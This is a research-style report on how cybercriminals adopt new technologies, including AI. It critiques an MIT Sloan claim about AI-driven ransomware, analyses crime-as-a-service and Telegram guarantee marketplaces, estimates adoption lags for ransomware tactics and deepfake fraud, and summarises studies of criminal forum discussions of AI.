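An April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), appeared to show that most gangs had already adopted AI. Its summary stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products. That September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from real-world data.

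Siegel and colleagues collected data on 2,811 real ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, labelled eight gangs as users of AI, and counted every attack by those gangs. They did not observe the use of AI in the attacks. The table shows the counts and the sources they cited for each gang.

| Gang | Attacks counted | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
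| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| Black Basta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security firm's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Notice of an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point report on a gang allegedly powered by AI |
| **Total** | **2,272** | |

The paper's headline figure, 80.83 per cent, comes from dividing 2,272 by 2,811. Even if every label had been right, it would have been the share of attacks by gangs that had used AI for something, even if only to translate one email. The labels were also poorly supported. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the government advisories mentions AI. Removing LockBit alone would cut the figure to 52 per cent, and counting only FunkSec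 would cut it to 2.6 per cent.

The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both date from 2017 and spread automatically through a known weakness in Windows. Oosthoek and colleagues call them poorly coded by later standards. Siegel and colleagues seem to have treated almost any automation as AI, which would make AI's spread among criminals look earlier and wider than it was.

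In late October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said he monitored many of the gangs and knew the claim was false. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the methods. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Dupont and colleagues describe the claim as "quickly debunked", but it had circulated for months, even though the paper itself contained the numbers that undermined it.

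### How gangs use AI

Beaumont went too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported both the Claude extortion campaign and a seller of AI-written ransomware. The campaign relied on threats to publish stolen data and did not lock files, so it was not ransomware in the narrowest sense. But gangs had been moving towards stealing data without locking files since 2021, and a definition that excludes this would leave out a growing part of their business.

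Another supposed first, the ransomware PromptLock, was a prototype built by university researchers, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* explains. The security firm ESET announced in 2025 that it had found PromptLock, which used a language model to write its own code during an attack. The prototype showed that such malware could be built, but not that any gang had built or wanted it.

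Reports from companies that investigate attacks offer little sign of widespread use of AI, though they are not well suited to finding it. An investigator can see that someone used a stolen password, but usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped to write the message that obtained it. Coveware's account of the second quarter of 2026 describes in detail how intruders got in, moved around and stole data, and does not mention AI. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) lists "growing concerns about AI" among the quarter's developments, but this is not a measure of how much attackers use it.

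Changes in how attacks begin are consistent with AI helping gangs deceive people. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organizations in 17 countries, malicious email and phishing became the most common causes of ransomware attacks, at 26 and 24 per cent. Unpatched software flaws, the leading cause for the previous three years, fell by 14 percentage points to 18 per cent. Chatbots make convincing emails easier to write, so they may have contributed. But gangs were also copying Scattered Spider's help-desk calls during this period, and better patching could explain part of the change.

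Some gangs still used people to solve the same problems. According to Coveware, Medusa approached the BBC employee through an English speaker it had hired to try to bribe insiders. Members of Silent Ransom have walked into law offices, posed as technical staff and persuaded employees to let them use their computers. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) warned senior partners at law firms that gangs were studying their online profiles to email and telephone them, and stressed that these gangs were not using sophisticated technical methods. A language model could do much of that research, but little research is needed when a website lists a partner's name, practice and direct telephone number.

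If an operator added a useful AI tool to its rented package, all its affiliates could use it at once, including those who would never have built or bought one. Affiliates who later moved to a competitor would expect the same tool there. Leak sites became a standard part of the service in roughly this way, and the same process would let AI spread through ransomware much faster than if each gang had to develop its own tools.

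## Markets that sell tools and services to offenders

Most ransomware affiliates rent software but can already break into a network. Other suppliers sell to almost anyone who pays, including people with no technical skill. This trade, known as crime-as-a-service, can bring a new technology to offenders who could not have built it themselves, although much of what an offender needs is hard to buy.

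### From a tool to a rented service

A criminal tool often becomes a product in stages. A skilled person builds it for their own use and later sells copies. Buyers struggle to make it work, so someone starts selling support. Eventually a supplier runs the whole tool as a service, and customers pay by the month.

Zeus, malware that stole banking passwords, went through most of these stages. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how it appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers still had to adapt it to each bank and find their own way to infect victims' computers. After the source code leaked, nobody needed to pay for the program. Suppliers instead charged a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it, so people who could not have done this themselves could now use Zeus.

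Software is easy to copy, so a seller can lose their income once one buyer shares it. Sellers can keep charging for servers, upkeep and support, which are harder to copy. For example, a customer can pass a phishing kit on to friends, but a supplier who also hosts the fake page can keep charging for the hosting.

Booters are services that knock websites or people's internet connections offline. These attacks first became well known as a protest tactic, in which many people directed traffic from their own computers at one target. Smaller groups then used networks of infected computers to harass people, and some online gamers wanted to disconnect their opponents. Owners of infected networks began selling their spare capacity through websites where a customer pays and names a target. *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (Van Wegberg, 2020) gives prices starting at $20 an attack.

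### The dull work behind a service

Customers who rent a service avoid most of the work, but the supplier still has to do it. Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters and studied archived posts from criminal forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep, such as renting servers, replacing those that hosting companies had shut down, and helping customers who could not figure out how to pay. Forum moderators checked posts by hand, often for nothing or for about $20 a month.

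Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its customers when its manager left. Many suppliers quit because the work was repetitive and earned them little respect. One person wrote in a chat channel, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it".

Boredom therefore limits the supply of criminal services, and AI could weaken that limit. When Collier and colleagues did their research, most of these groups lacked the skill to automate their routine work. An AI agent that can monitor servers, answer customers and sort forum posts takes much less skill to use, and it keeps running however tedious the work is. One person might then run a service that used to need a team. Customers could get cheaper and more reliable versions of existing services.

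Some of the work would be harder to hand over to an AI agent. Hosting companies, payment firms and the police keep shutting booters down, and operators recover by trial and error, often without understanding why a fix works. An agent could set up a replacement server, but only if a company will host it. Many booters resell the capacity of larger ones, and one provider said 70 per cent of their attack power came from other sites. If AI lets more people open booters, many of the new ones may depend on the same few suppliers, and closing one supplier would disrupt every booter that relies on it.

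### How much of a crime is for sale

If every part of a crime were for sale, someone with money and no skill could put one together. Van Wegberg and co-authors examined how close the market came to this between 2011 and 2017. They broke eight criminal business models, such as extortion and card fraud, into 13 components that an offender might buy. They then looked for those components on eight anonymous marketplaces, including Silk Road and AlphaBay, which mostly sold drugs.

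The researchers labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a program to sort about 44,000. The program was right roughly three-quarters of the time, so the figures for small categories are approximate. To estimate revenue, the researchers counted each buyer's review as one sale at the price advertised at the time. The result is a minimum estimate because not every buyer leaves a review.

| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue | Median price |
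|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,280 | $7.34 |
| Phone services | 261 | $74,587 | $9.90 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Networks of infected computers | 125 | $46,904 | $14.73 |
| Exploits for software flaws | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,070 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 | $5.70 |
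| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 | $16.40 |

Even with keyword searches, the researchers found no listings for the other three components: malicious JavaScript, customer service for victims, and code that alters a bank's web page in the victim's browser.

Cash-out accounts for 93 per cent of the revenue in the table, and the other nine components together earned only about $610,000 in six years. But cash-out is defined broadly here, and the most popular listings were for card numbers, some stolen and some computer-generated, and guides to making money. Someone who buys a stolen card number still has to turn it into cash without getting caught, so the purchase doesn't remove the cash-out bottleneck.

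Van Wegberg compares these small sums with the FBI's estimate that ransomware made over $1 billion in 2016. Profits on that scale should have attracted newcomers, and if they could have bought all the parts they needed, sales of parts should have risen steeply. Sales grew much more slowly, which suggests that some steps were still hard to outsource.

The comparison is weakened because anonymous marketplaces suit one-off sales between strangers, while ransomware operators offered affiliate programmes elsewhere. The study also left out subscriptions and most non-English services, and its data end in 2017. Its results are better evidence about offenders who buy parts one at a time than about those who rent a complete service.

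Some work is also too specialized to sell to strangers. Criminals who infect thousands of bank customers can use standard malware and buy infected computers in bulk. But those who spend months inside a single bank's systems may have to change their methods daily, and an outside supplier might steal their idea. AI could help with this kind of work because an offender can give an agent a specialized task without finding and trusting another criminal. A chatbot could also provide customer service, which nobody was selling.

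### Why buyers get cheated

A buyer on a criminal forum often can't tell whether a tool works before paying for it. The seller may be unable to prove that it does, because explaining an attack can give the method away. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) compares this with economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which bad products drive out good ones.

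Suppose half the sellers of a tool offer a working version worth $1,000 and the other half offer a worthless one. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than $500. If the working version costs $700 to make, the honest sellers leave the market and only the worthless version remains. A seller may also take the money and deliver nothing, since the buyer can't go to court and the seller can return under another name.

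Markets have several partial remedies. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. Reviews show how a seller has treated earlier customers, and some forums admit only people who pay a fee, pass an interview or know a member. But the administrators of Evolution, one of the eight marketplaces in van Wegberg's data, ended it with an exit scam, disappearing with their users' money. Campobasso and colleagues got into one vetted forum by giving generic answers to its questions, and the police could presumably do the same.

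Reviews also favour sellers who already have good reputations. Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020) found in *Go See a Specialist?* that a vendor's profile predicted sales better than the product's features did. An unknown seller with an excellent AI tool may therefore sell less than a trusted seller with a mediocre one. Buyers of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT also struggle to judge quality.

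Campobasso and colleagues searched 23 forums for 836 aliases used by indicted cybercriminals. They counted a forum as successful if they found evidence there of the trade that had led to an arrest. Successful forums resembled one another more than unsuccessful ones did. Administrators of successful forums were more likely to stay neutral in trades, verify sellers and have a financial reason to keep the market working. An administrator who earns steady fees, for example, has less to gain from stealing the money held in escrow.

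Arrests are an imperfect measure of success, because the police may watch some forums more closely than others, and a forum with no match may host serious trade that nobody has prosecuted. Still, the result is a reason not to treat all forums alike. A few posts about an AI tool by proven sellers on a well-run forum could matter more than thousands on a forum where beginners mostly swindle each other.

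### Guarantee marketplaces in Southeast Asia

Chinese-language guarantee marketplaces have dealt with the trust problem on a much larger scale. They consist of Telegram chat groups where thousands of merchants sell to fraud operators. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic, explains that each merchant leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which can use it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. Customers pay in Tether.

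Merchants offer personal data on potential victims, SIM cards, social media accounts, fake investment websites and, above all, ways to launder money. Some have sold tasers and electrified shackles. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes a rule that forbids merchants to trade on two guarantee marketplaces at once. Tajin Group, which sells phishing, card theft and laundering services, stopped trading on Dabai Guarantee in April 2026 and opened on Xinbi Guarantee around May.

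The largest of these marketplaces, Huione Guarantee, opened in 2021 as part of a Cambodian conglomerate and handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road. The two figures probably measure different things. When a launderer exchanges $1 million of stolen money, the whole million can count towards the marketplace's total, even if the launderer's fee is only a small part of it. The billions are therefore a better measure of how much money passed through guarantee marketplaces than of how much offenders spent on tools.

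### What happened after the closures

In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut Huione's parent company off from the financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels. Huione tried to move its users to another app, ChatMe, but few went, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. Huione then announced it was closing and encouraged merchants to join Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a large stake. Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from the Chinese police.

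Telegram also banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but Xinbi quickly created new ones. Telegram let these stay up, arguing that such markets helped Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) estimates that Xinbi's daily income from transfers nearly doubled between May and December 2025. Xinbi also promoted its own wallet and an encrypted messaging app, SafeW, which gave its users an alternative if Telegram banned its channels again.

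In September 2026, the United States sanctioned the Xinbi marketplace and the companies that developed its wallet and messaging app (US Treasury, *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, 2026). Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the authorities also obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels and seized $52.8 million from 52 digital wallets. Robinson had estimated Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day, so the seizure equaled about a day and a half of transactions. Losing the channels may have hurt Xinbi more than losing the money. Xinbi told users that it would switch from Tether to USDD, a cryptocurrency that is harder to seize, and Robinson expected it to try to relaunch.

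After a marketplace closes, its merchants can reopen elsewhere within weeks, as Tajin Group did, and bring their skills and any new tools with them. But closures can still reduce trade. Huione's failed move to ChatMe suggests that many customers won't follow a marketplace to an unfamiliar app. Xinbi grew, but it may not have replaced all the trade that Huione and Tudou had handled.

### Sellers of face-swapping and voice software

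TRM Labs and Reddick both include deepfake tools among the goods on Xinbi. Neither gives prices or sales figures, so the adverts show that the tools were available but not how many fraudsters bought them. UNODC found sellers offering on-site installation. They evidently expected some customers to have premises and several computers, which fits a scam company better than a person working alone at home.

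On-site installation also eases the trust problem. A manager can watch a face-swapping program run on the company's own computers before paying for it, whereas the buyer of a secret software exploit may have to take the seller's word. Face-swapping software may therefore spread through criminal markets more easily than tools that are harder to test before buying. The manager can still misjudge the program, because software that works for two minutes in an office may fail during a long call with a suspicious victim.

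### Novices or established groups

Who buys depends on the market. On the eight marketplaces van Wegberg studied, goods for individual consumers, such as fake documents and streaming accounts, brought in about $7 million, nearly as much as components for criminal businesses. Guides alone brought in $2.6 million, far more than malware. Beginners are the most likely buyers of guides, though a guide may make more money for its seller than for its reader. Booters also serve many people who only want to win a game or annoy someone.

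Guarantee marketplaces seem to depend more on established groups. The US Treasury lists scam centre operators, laundering networks and North Korean hackers among Xinbi's users. *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Wired's account of how such markets grew alongside the scam compounds by selling them laundering and other services. Some of the goods sold, such as electrified shackles, are useful only to groups that hold workers captive.

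Novices can use these marketplaces too. TRM Labs argues that Xinbi made it easier to start committing financial crime because it guaranteed transactions while barely vetting its users. Xinbi's Telegram channels had 657,643 subscribers, while Reddick reports about 4,600 vendors. Some subscribers may have been inactive, duplicates or investigators. Novices may also be underrepresented in official accounts, because governments are more likely to name a famous syndicate than a beginner who bought one stolen database.

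Established groups could therefore provide most of the vendors' income while novices make up most of the customers. Tether payments leave a public record, so researchers who can identify the vendors' wallets could test this by measuring what share of that income comes from a few large buyers.

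## How long adoption has taken

A criminal market can offer a new tool to thousands of buyers at once, but the buyers may take years to make it part of their work. Estimates of how long this takes differ widely, often because people choose different start or end points for adoption.

Adoption time can be measured as three lags, all starting when the technology became available. The first-use lag ends with the first documented crime that used the technology. The repeated-use lag ends when at least three groups have used it. The routine-use lag ends when it features in more than half of the relevant crimes or, if those crimes aren't counted, when offenders describe it as everyday work. A new business practice has no release date, so its lags start when the last tool it needed was in place.

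### Four months or seven years

Double extortion shows how much these choices matter. Gangs had what they needed by 2013, when CryptoLocker's victims were paying ransoms in Bitcoin. Six years later, in November 2019, Maze published a victim's files. Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Up 33% As Maze and Sodinokibi Proliferate in Q1 2020* (2020) calls the tactic "virtually non-existent" in the last quarter of 2019, but lists seven kinds of ransomware whose users regularly practised it by the end of March 2020. By the fourth quarter of 2020, 70 per cent of cases included a threat to publish stolen data, according to Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands*.

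Double extortion took more than six years from 2013 to reach several groups and about seven to become routine. If the count starts at Maze's first leak instead, it reached several groups in about four months and became routine in about a year.

Gangs probably waited so long to add a second threat because they had little need for one until enough victims could restore their files from backups. The tactic probably spread quickly after Maze tried it because rivals could watch the results on a public website. Coveware's *Q4 doxxing victim trends* (2021) counts nearly two dozen kinds of ransomware with leak sites, up from two or three gangs that named their victims a year earlier.

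### Deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces modern deepfakes to late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" released face-swapped videos, mostly pornography that used celebrities' faces without their consent. Deepfakes were therefore used for sexual abuse from the start, while fraudsters took longer to find a use for them.

Deepfake fraud started with voices. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes how fraudsters imitated a German chief executive in 2019 to deceive a European energy company. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) cites a report that put the loss at $243,000. In 2020, a caller using a company director's cloned voice asked a bank manager for an urgent transfer, in a fraud that took $35 million. Neither case involved a fake face. If voice cloning and face-swapping count as one technology, deepfakes reached fraud within two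 years of the Reddit videos, but the best-known face-swapping fraud came more than six years after those videos.

That fraud cost the engineering company Arup about $25 million. A finance employee authorized the payments after a video call in which every other participant was fake. AB magazine's *Global fraud surges* describes what appears to be the same case, with a total of HK$200 million sent in 15 transactions. In May 2024, a CNN report cited in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) publicly identified Arup as the victim. The case is weak evidence of live face-swapping, because fraudsters can also play prepared footage on a video call. Later in 2024, UNODC found that the face-swapping software on sale still worked too poorly in real time for many criminal groups.

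Incident counts suggest that 2023 was the turning point. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. Incidents were rare through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the paper dated the lasting increase to March 2022 and linked it to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop did not appear until 2023, so it cannot explain a change in 2022. When the paper divided the same data into more periods, the only high-risk period began in 2023, which fits the software's release better.

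*Small models, big threats* (2026) also dates voice-cloning fraud against families to 2023 and describes it as "affecting" about 25 per cent of Americans. That figure appears to include adults who only knew someone who had experienced such a scam. If 1 adult in 100 had experienced one, and each adult would know of any case among 30 people, themselves included, about 26 per cent would report that they or someone they knew had experienced one.

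By December 2025, police in Vietnam had arrested three South Koreans they linked to a deepfake romance scam ring. Two months later, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Within four days The Guardian reported this as a study's finding, although Abraham and colleagues point out that it came from an informal blog post. A list of incidents can show that many fraudsters use deepfakes, but not that most do, because it leaves out frauds committed without them.

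### Nine innovations compared

The table applies the three lags to nine innovations. The numbers in brackets are years since the necessary tools became available. "By" means the true date may be earlier.

| Innovation | Tools available | First documented use | Several groups | Routine use | First known adopter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ransoms | 2009 | 2013 (4) | By 2016 (7) | By 2019 (10) | CryptoLocker's operators | Krebs on Security, Oosthoek and colleagues, Coveware |
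| Affiliate ransomware | 2013 | 2016 (3) | By 2018 (5) | 2019 (6) | Possibly Locky | Oosthoek and colleagues, Krebs on Security |
| Double extortion | 2013 | 2019 (6) | Early 2020 (7) | Late 2020 (7) | Maze | Coveware |
| Mass extortion without locking files | 2013 | 2021 (8) | By 2026 (13) | Not shown | Clop | Coveware |
| Ransoms in Monero | 2014 | By 2020 (6) | By 2020 (6) | Not by 2025 (over 11) | Unknown | Coveware, Chainalysis |
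| Business email compromise | 1990s | Unknown | Unknown | By 2025 | Unknown | FBI |
| Voice cloning in fraud | No clear date | 2019 | By 2023 | Not shown | Unidentified fraudsters | *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, *Small models, big threats* |
| Live face-swapping in fraud | 2017 | By 2024 (7) | By 2025 (8) | By 2025, for short calls in some compounds (8) | Unclear | UNODC, Gressel and colleagues |
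| Language models in scam conversations | 2022 | No firm date | By 2024 (2) | Late 2024, in some compounds (2) | Unclear | UNODC, Gressel and colleagues |

Business email compromise (BEC) required only email and a company that paid invoices. An analyst can say little about how long offenders took to adopt it, because nobody recorded the first time someone sent false bank details. Police probably recorded early cases as hacked accounts or forged invoices. With voice cloning, it is unclear when offenders could have started, because a laboratory demonstration, a paid service and a free app can arrive years apart, and offenders with different skills could begin at each stage.

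Whether live face-swapping was adopted slowly or quickly depends on the start date. It took about eight years from the Reddit videos of 2017 to become routine in even some scam compounds, but no more than about two years from the release of Roop in 2023.

Several of the known first adopters were already experienced. CryptoLocker's alleged author controlled a huge network of infected computers, and Clop could pay for a previously unknown software flaw. But investigators watch large groups more closely, so a lone offender may have used some of these methods earlier, unnoticed.

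### Fitting a curve to double extortion

For double extortion there are enough data to estimate the speed of adoption and not only its dates. The usual model is the logistic curve, a mathematical version of Rogers's S-shape. It assumes that a practice spreads when people who do not use it learn from people who do, so growth is slow when users are scarce and slow again when few non-users remain. If p is the share using the practice and b is the speed of its spread, then:

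dp/dt = b·p·(1 − p)

On such a curve, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount b in every period, so two observations are enough for a rough estimate.

The share Coveware reported rose from 8.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2020 to 70 per cent in the fourth. The log-odds therefore rose from −2.35 to 0.85, or by about 1.07 a quarter. Going from 10 per cent to 90 per cent requires a rise of 4.39 in the log-odds, which takes about 4.1 quarters at that rate, or just over a year.

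But the 8.7 per cent covers cases in which the gang actually stole data, while the 70 per cent covers cases in which it threatened to publish data. Coveware's *Ransomware Attacks Fracture Between Enterprise and Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2020) reports theft in 22 per cent of second-quarter cases and a threat in 30 per cent. Coveware's *Ransomware Demands continue to rise as Data Exfiltration becomes common* (2020) puts threats at almost 50 per cent in the third quarter. If we count only threats, the shares are 30, 50 and 70 per cent, and the log-odds rise by 0.85 a quarter. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 5.2 quarters, or nearly 16 months.

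The next year's figures show that this curve is also too simple. Threats appeared in 77 per cent of cases in the first quarter of 2021 (Coveware, *Ransomware attack vectors shift as new software vulnerability exploits abound*, 2021) and 81 per cent in the second (Coveware, cited in Sjouwerman, *Ransomware Extortion Attacks Continue to Rise in Frequency*, 2021). Growth then almost stopped, with 83.3 per cent in the third quarter (Coveware, *Ransomware attackers down shift to ‘Mid-Game’ hunting in Q3 2021*, 2021) and 84 per cent in the fourth (Coveware, *Law enforcement pressure forces ransomware groups to refine tactics in Q4 2021*, 2022).

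Capping the share p at K solves the problem. The quantity that follows a straight line is then ln(p/(K − p)) instead of ln(p/(1 − p)). The last column below comes from a least-squares fit of this line to all seven quarters, with K set at 85 per cent.

| Quarter | Cases with a threat to leak data | Curve from 2020 figures, no ceiling | Curve with 85 per cent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 30% | 30% | 34% |
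| Q3 2020 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Q4 2020 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| Q1 2021 | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Q2 2021 | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Q3 2021 | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| Q4 2021 | 84% | 99% | 84% |

With the ceiling, the fitted line rises by 0.84 a quarter, and the share takes 5.2 quarters to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum. Setting the ceiling, K, at 90 per cent lengthens the climb to almost eight quarters, though that curve misses the first observation by nine points. Someone who fitted the simpler curve at the end of 2020 would have estimated the speed well but expected almost every gang to use the tactic within a year.

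Part of the rise may also reflect a change in Coveware's clients. Their median size grew from 62 employees in the first quarter of 2020 to 234 in the fourth. Coveware found that affiliate programmes that vet their members tended to attack larger companies and were much more likely to steal data as well as lock files. More large clients would therefore have raised the share even if no gang had changed its methods. Some gangs also falsely claimed to have stolen data, so the threat was more common than actual theft.

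The tactic has lasted. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* reports that attackers stole data in 94 per cent of incidents in 2025, and Coveware observed theft in 76 per cent of cases in the second quarter of 2026. These figures can't be used to extend the curve because they count thefts rather than threats.

### Innovations that stayed rare

A table that lists only successful adoptions makes offenders look faster than they are. Suppose gangs try ten ideas, and two become routine within a year while the other eight never do. The successes take less than a year on average, but a new idea has only a one-in-five chance of becoming routine in that time.

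Adoption of Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than Bitcoin, stalled when it depended on victims. Some gangs were asking for Monero by early 2020, yet 99 per cent of the payments in Coveware's cases were in Bitcoin. Coveware attributes this mainly to Bitcoin being easier for victims to buy. Gangs did exchange Bitcoin for Monero when laundering the payments, which they could do without the victim's cooperation.

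Other methods spread and then stop making money. Clop's campaigns of mass data theft earned it tens of millions of dollars in 2021. According to Veeam, close to 20 per cent of victims paid after a similar campaign in 2023, about 2.5 per cent after another a few months later, and none after the one in 2024. Veeam expected more gangs to return to locking files, which Akira and Qilin were still doing. But by the second quarter of 2026, Akira's share of Coveware's cases had fallen from 14 to 8 per cent and Qilin had dropped out of the top five, while ShinyHunters, which concentrates on stealing data, held 12 per cent. Evidently, some gangs don't quickly abandon a method when its income falls.

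Experts have also predicted deepfake crimes that did not happen when expected. Raza examined 389 research papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 71 per cent dealt with videos of public figures, while none focused on detecting deepfakes during live scam calls. Researchers studied videos of public figures partly because they feared that such videos would swing elections, but Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of the major elections of 2024. It is hard to prove that any single video changed a result, however, and Raza acknowledges that a fake audio recording in Slovakia in 2023 is a stronger candidate for having done so.

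A demonstration can also be mistaken for adoption. Dating the adoption of AI-powered ransomware from the first reports about PromptLock would have been a mistake, because PromptLock was a university prototype that no gang was known to have used.

### Late detection and inflated counts

The first criminal uses of a technology often come to light long after they happen. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to surface, while the median delay after 2021 was one day. If analysts date a crime by its first report, faster reporting alone will make newer technologies seem to spread more quickly. For example, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* dates the $35 million voice-cloning fraud to 2020, but the Philadelphia Fed's *AI-enabled fraud is on the rise* dates it to October 2021, which was probably when the case became public.

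Counts also grow when people search harder. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, including one from 2020. Its later roundup (2026) describes new searches of Balkan news for cases it had missed. Counts also depend on how cases are defined. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 documented cases worldwide from 2019 to 2025, whereas TechRound reports 132 AI fraud cases for 2025 alone.

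Abraham and colleagues tested how well media-based counts track real events by comparing media-based and official counts of self-driving car collisions, all of which operators must report to the state of California. The monthly counts were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.12). Deepfake fraud has no official count, so nobody can check whether media-based counts track it any better.

Companies' own counts can overstate the growth in adoption. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, announced that deepfake incidents had risen tenfold between 2022 and 2023. A company can record more incidents because criminals attempt more, but also because it has more customers or its software has become better at spotting fakes. Other errors make adoption look smaller than it is. Raza notes that some voice-cloning fraud is counted as business email compromise (BEC), and those records may not include how the offender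 deceived the employee.

Repeated use is hard to measure because criminals often change names, so several names can refer to one set of people who learned the method once. Coveware's list of gangs that practised double extortion in mid-2020 includes both Maze and Sekhmet, which Coveware later described as related. Krebs on Security traces BitPaymer, DoppelPaymer and Grief to one criminal group.

### What separates fast from slow

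Double extortion spread quickly because it changed how gangs did business and required little new technology. Collier and Clayton describe the other main innovations in recent cybercrime similarly. For example, when offenders began trying leaked passwords on many websites, they were reorganizing an existing crime.

Later users of double extortion also published victims' data faster. Maze, DoppelPaymer and REvil each took about six months to publish the data of 50 victims, according to Coveware. NetWalker took three months, Conti six weeks and Egregor three weeks. Egregor probably benefited from affiliates who had moved from Maze, and Coveware suspected that Egregor's total was artificially high. Even without Egregor, the pattern suggests that later groups avoided some of the trial and error that earlier ones went through.

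Adoption takes longer when users must adapt and maintain the technology. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on research into legitimate software companies, which often need a long time to fit an innovation to their own work. Criminals have the same problem, with less money and no outside investors. Live face-swapping is one such technology, because an operator needs suitable computers, software that keeps working during a real call, and someone to fix it when it fails.

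Language models have spread quickly for some uses and slowly for others. Anyone who could type could use ChatGPT to translate or draft a message, and Gressel and colleagues' interviewees in the compounds did so daily. Far fewer interviewees described one worker supervising several AI-written conversations. This setup required someone to connect the model to messaging accounts, keep track of each victim and deal with mistakes.

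Affiliate ransomware is a partial exception, because it was a new business practice but still took about three years to go from first reports to widespread use. It also required an operator to maintain software, run a payment system and persuade affiliates that they would receive their share. How much building, upkeep and cooperation an innovation requires therefore seems to predict how quickly it spreads better than whether it counts as a technology or a business practice. Nine cases are too few to test this properly, particularly since several lack reliable dates.

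## What offenders' forums show about AI use

Researchers can date the first criminal use of a technology only if somebody detects the crime. On criminal forums, they can see an earlier stage, when offenders hear about a tool, ask each other about it and decide whether to try it. Two large studies of forum posts about AI found a lot of interest but much less practical use.

### How the researchers chose what to read

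Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a security company that monitors about 170 criminal forums and employs one of the three authors. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 that seemed to discuss malicious uses of AI. The researchers checked a summary of each and kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. They excluded threads about AI-made pornography, long lists of free tools, and threads about automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like attempts to swindle other members.

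Nearly half of the 163 conversations came from XSS and Exploit, two forums that vet their members. The researchers rated 39.9 per cent of the conversations as low in expertise, meaning that nobody showed knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. In another 28.2 per cent, people could discuss a model's weaknesses and suggest solutions. In the remaining 31.9 per cent, people seemed able to design and run AI systems. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a single expert could raise the rating of a thread full of beginners. Even so, they show that AI interested people with more expertise as well as beginners.

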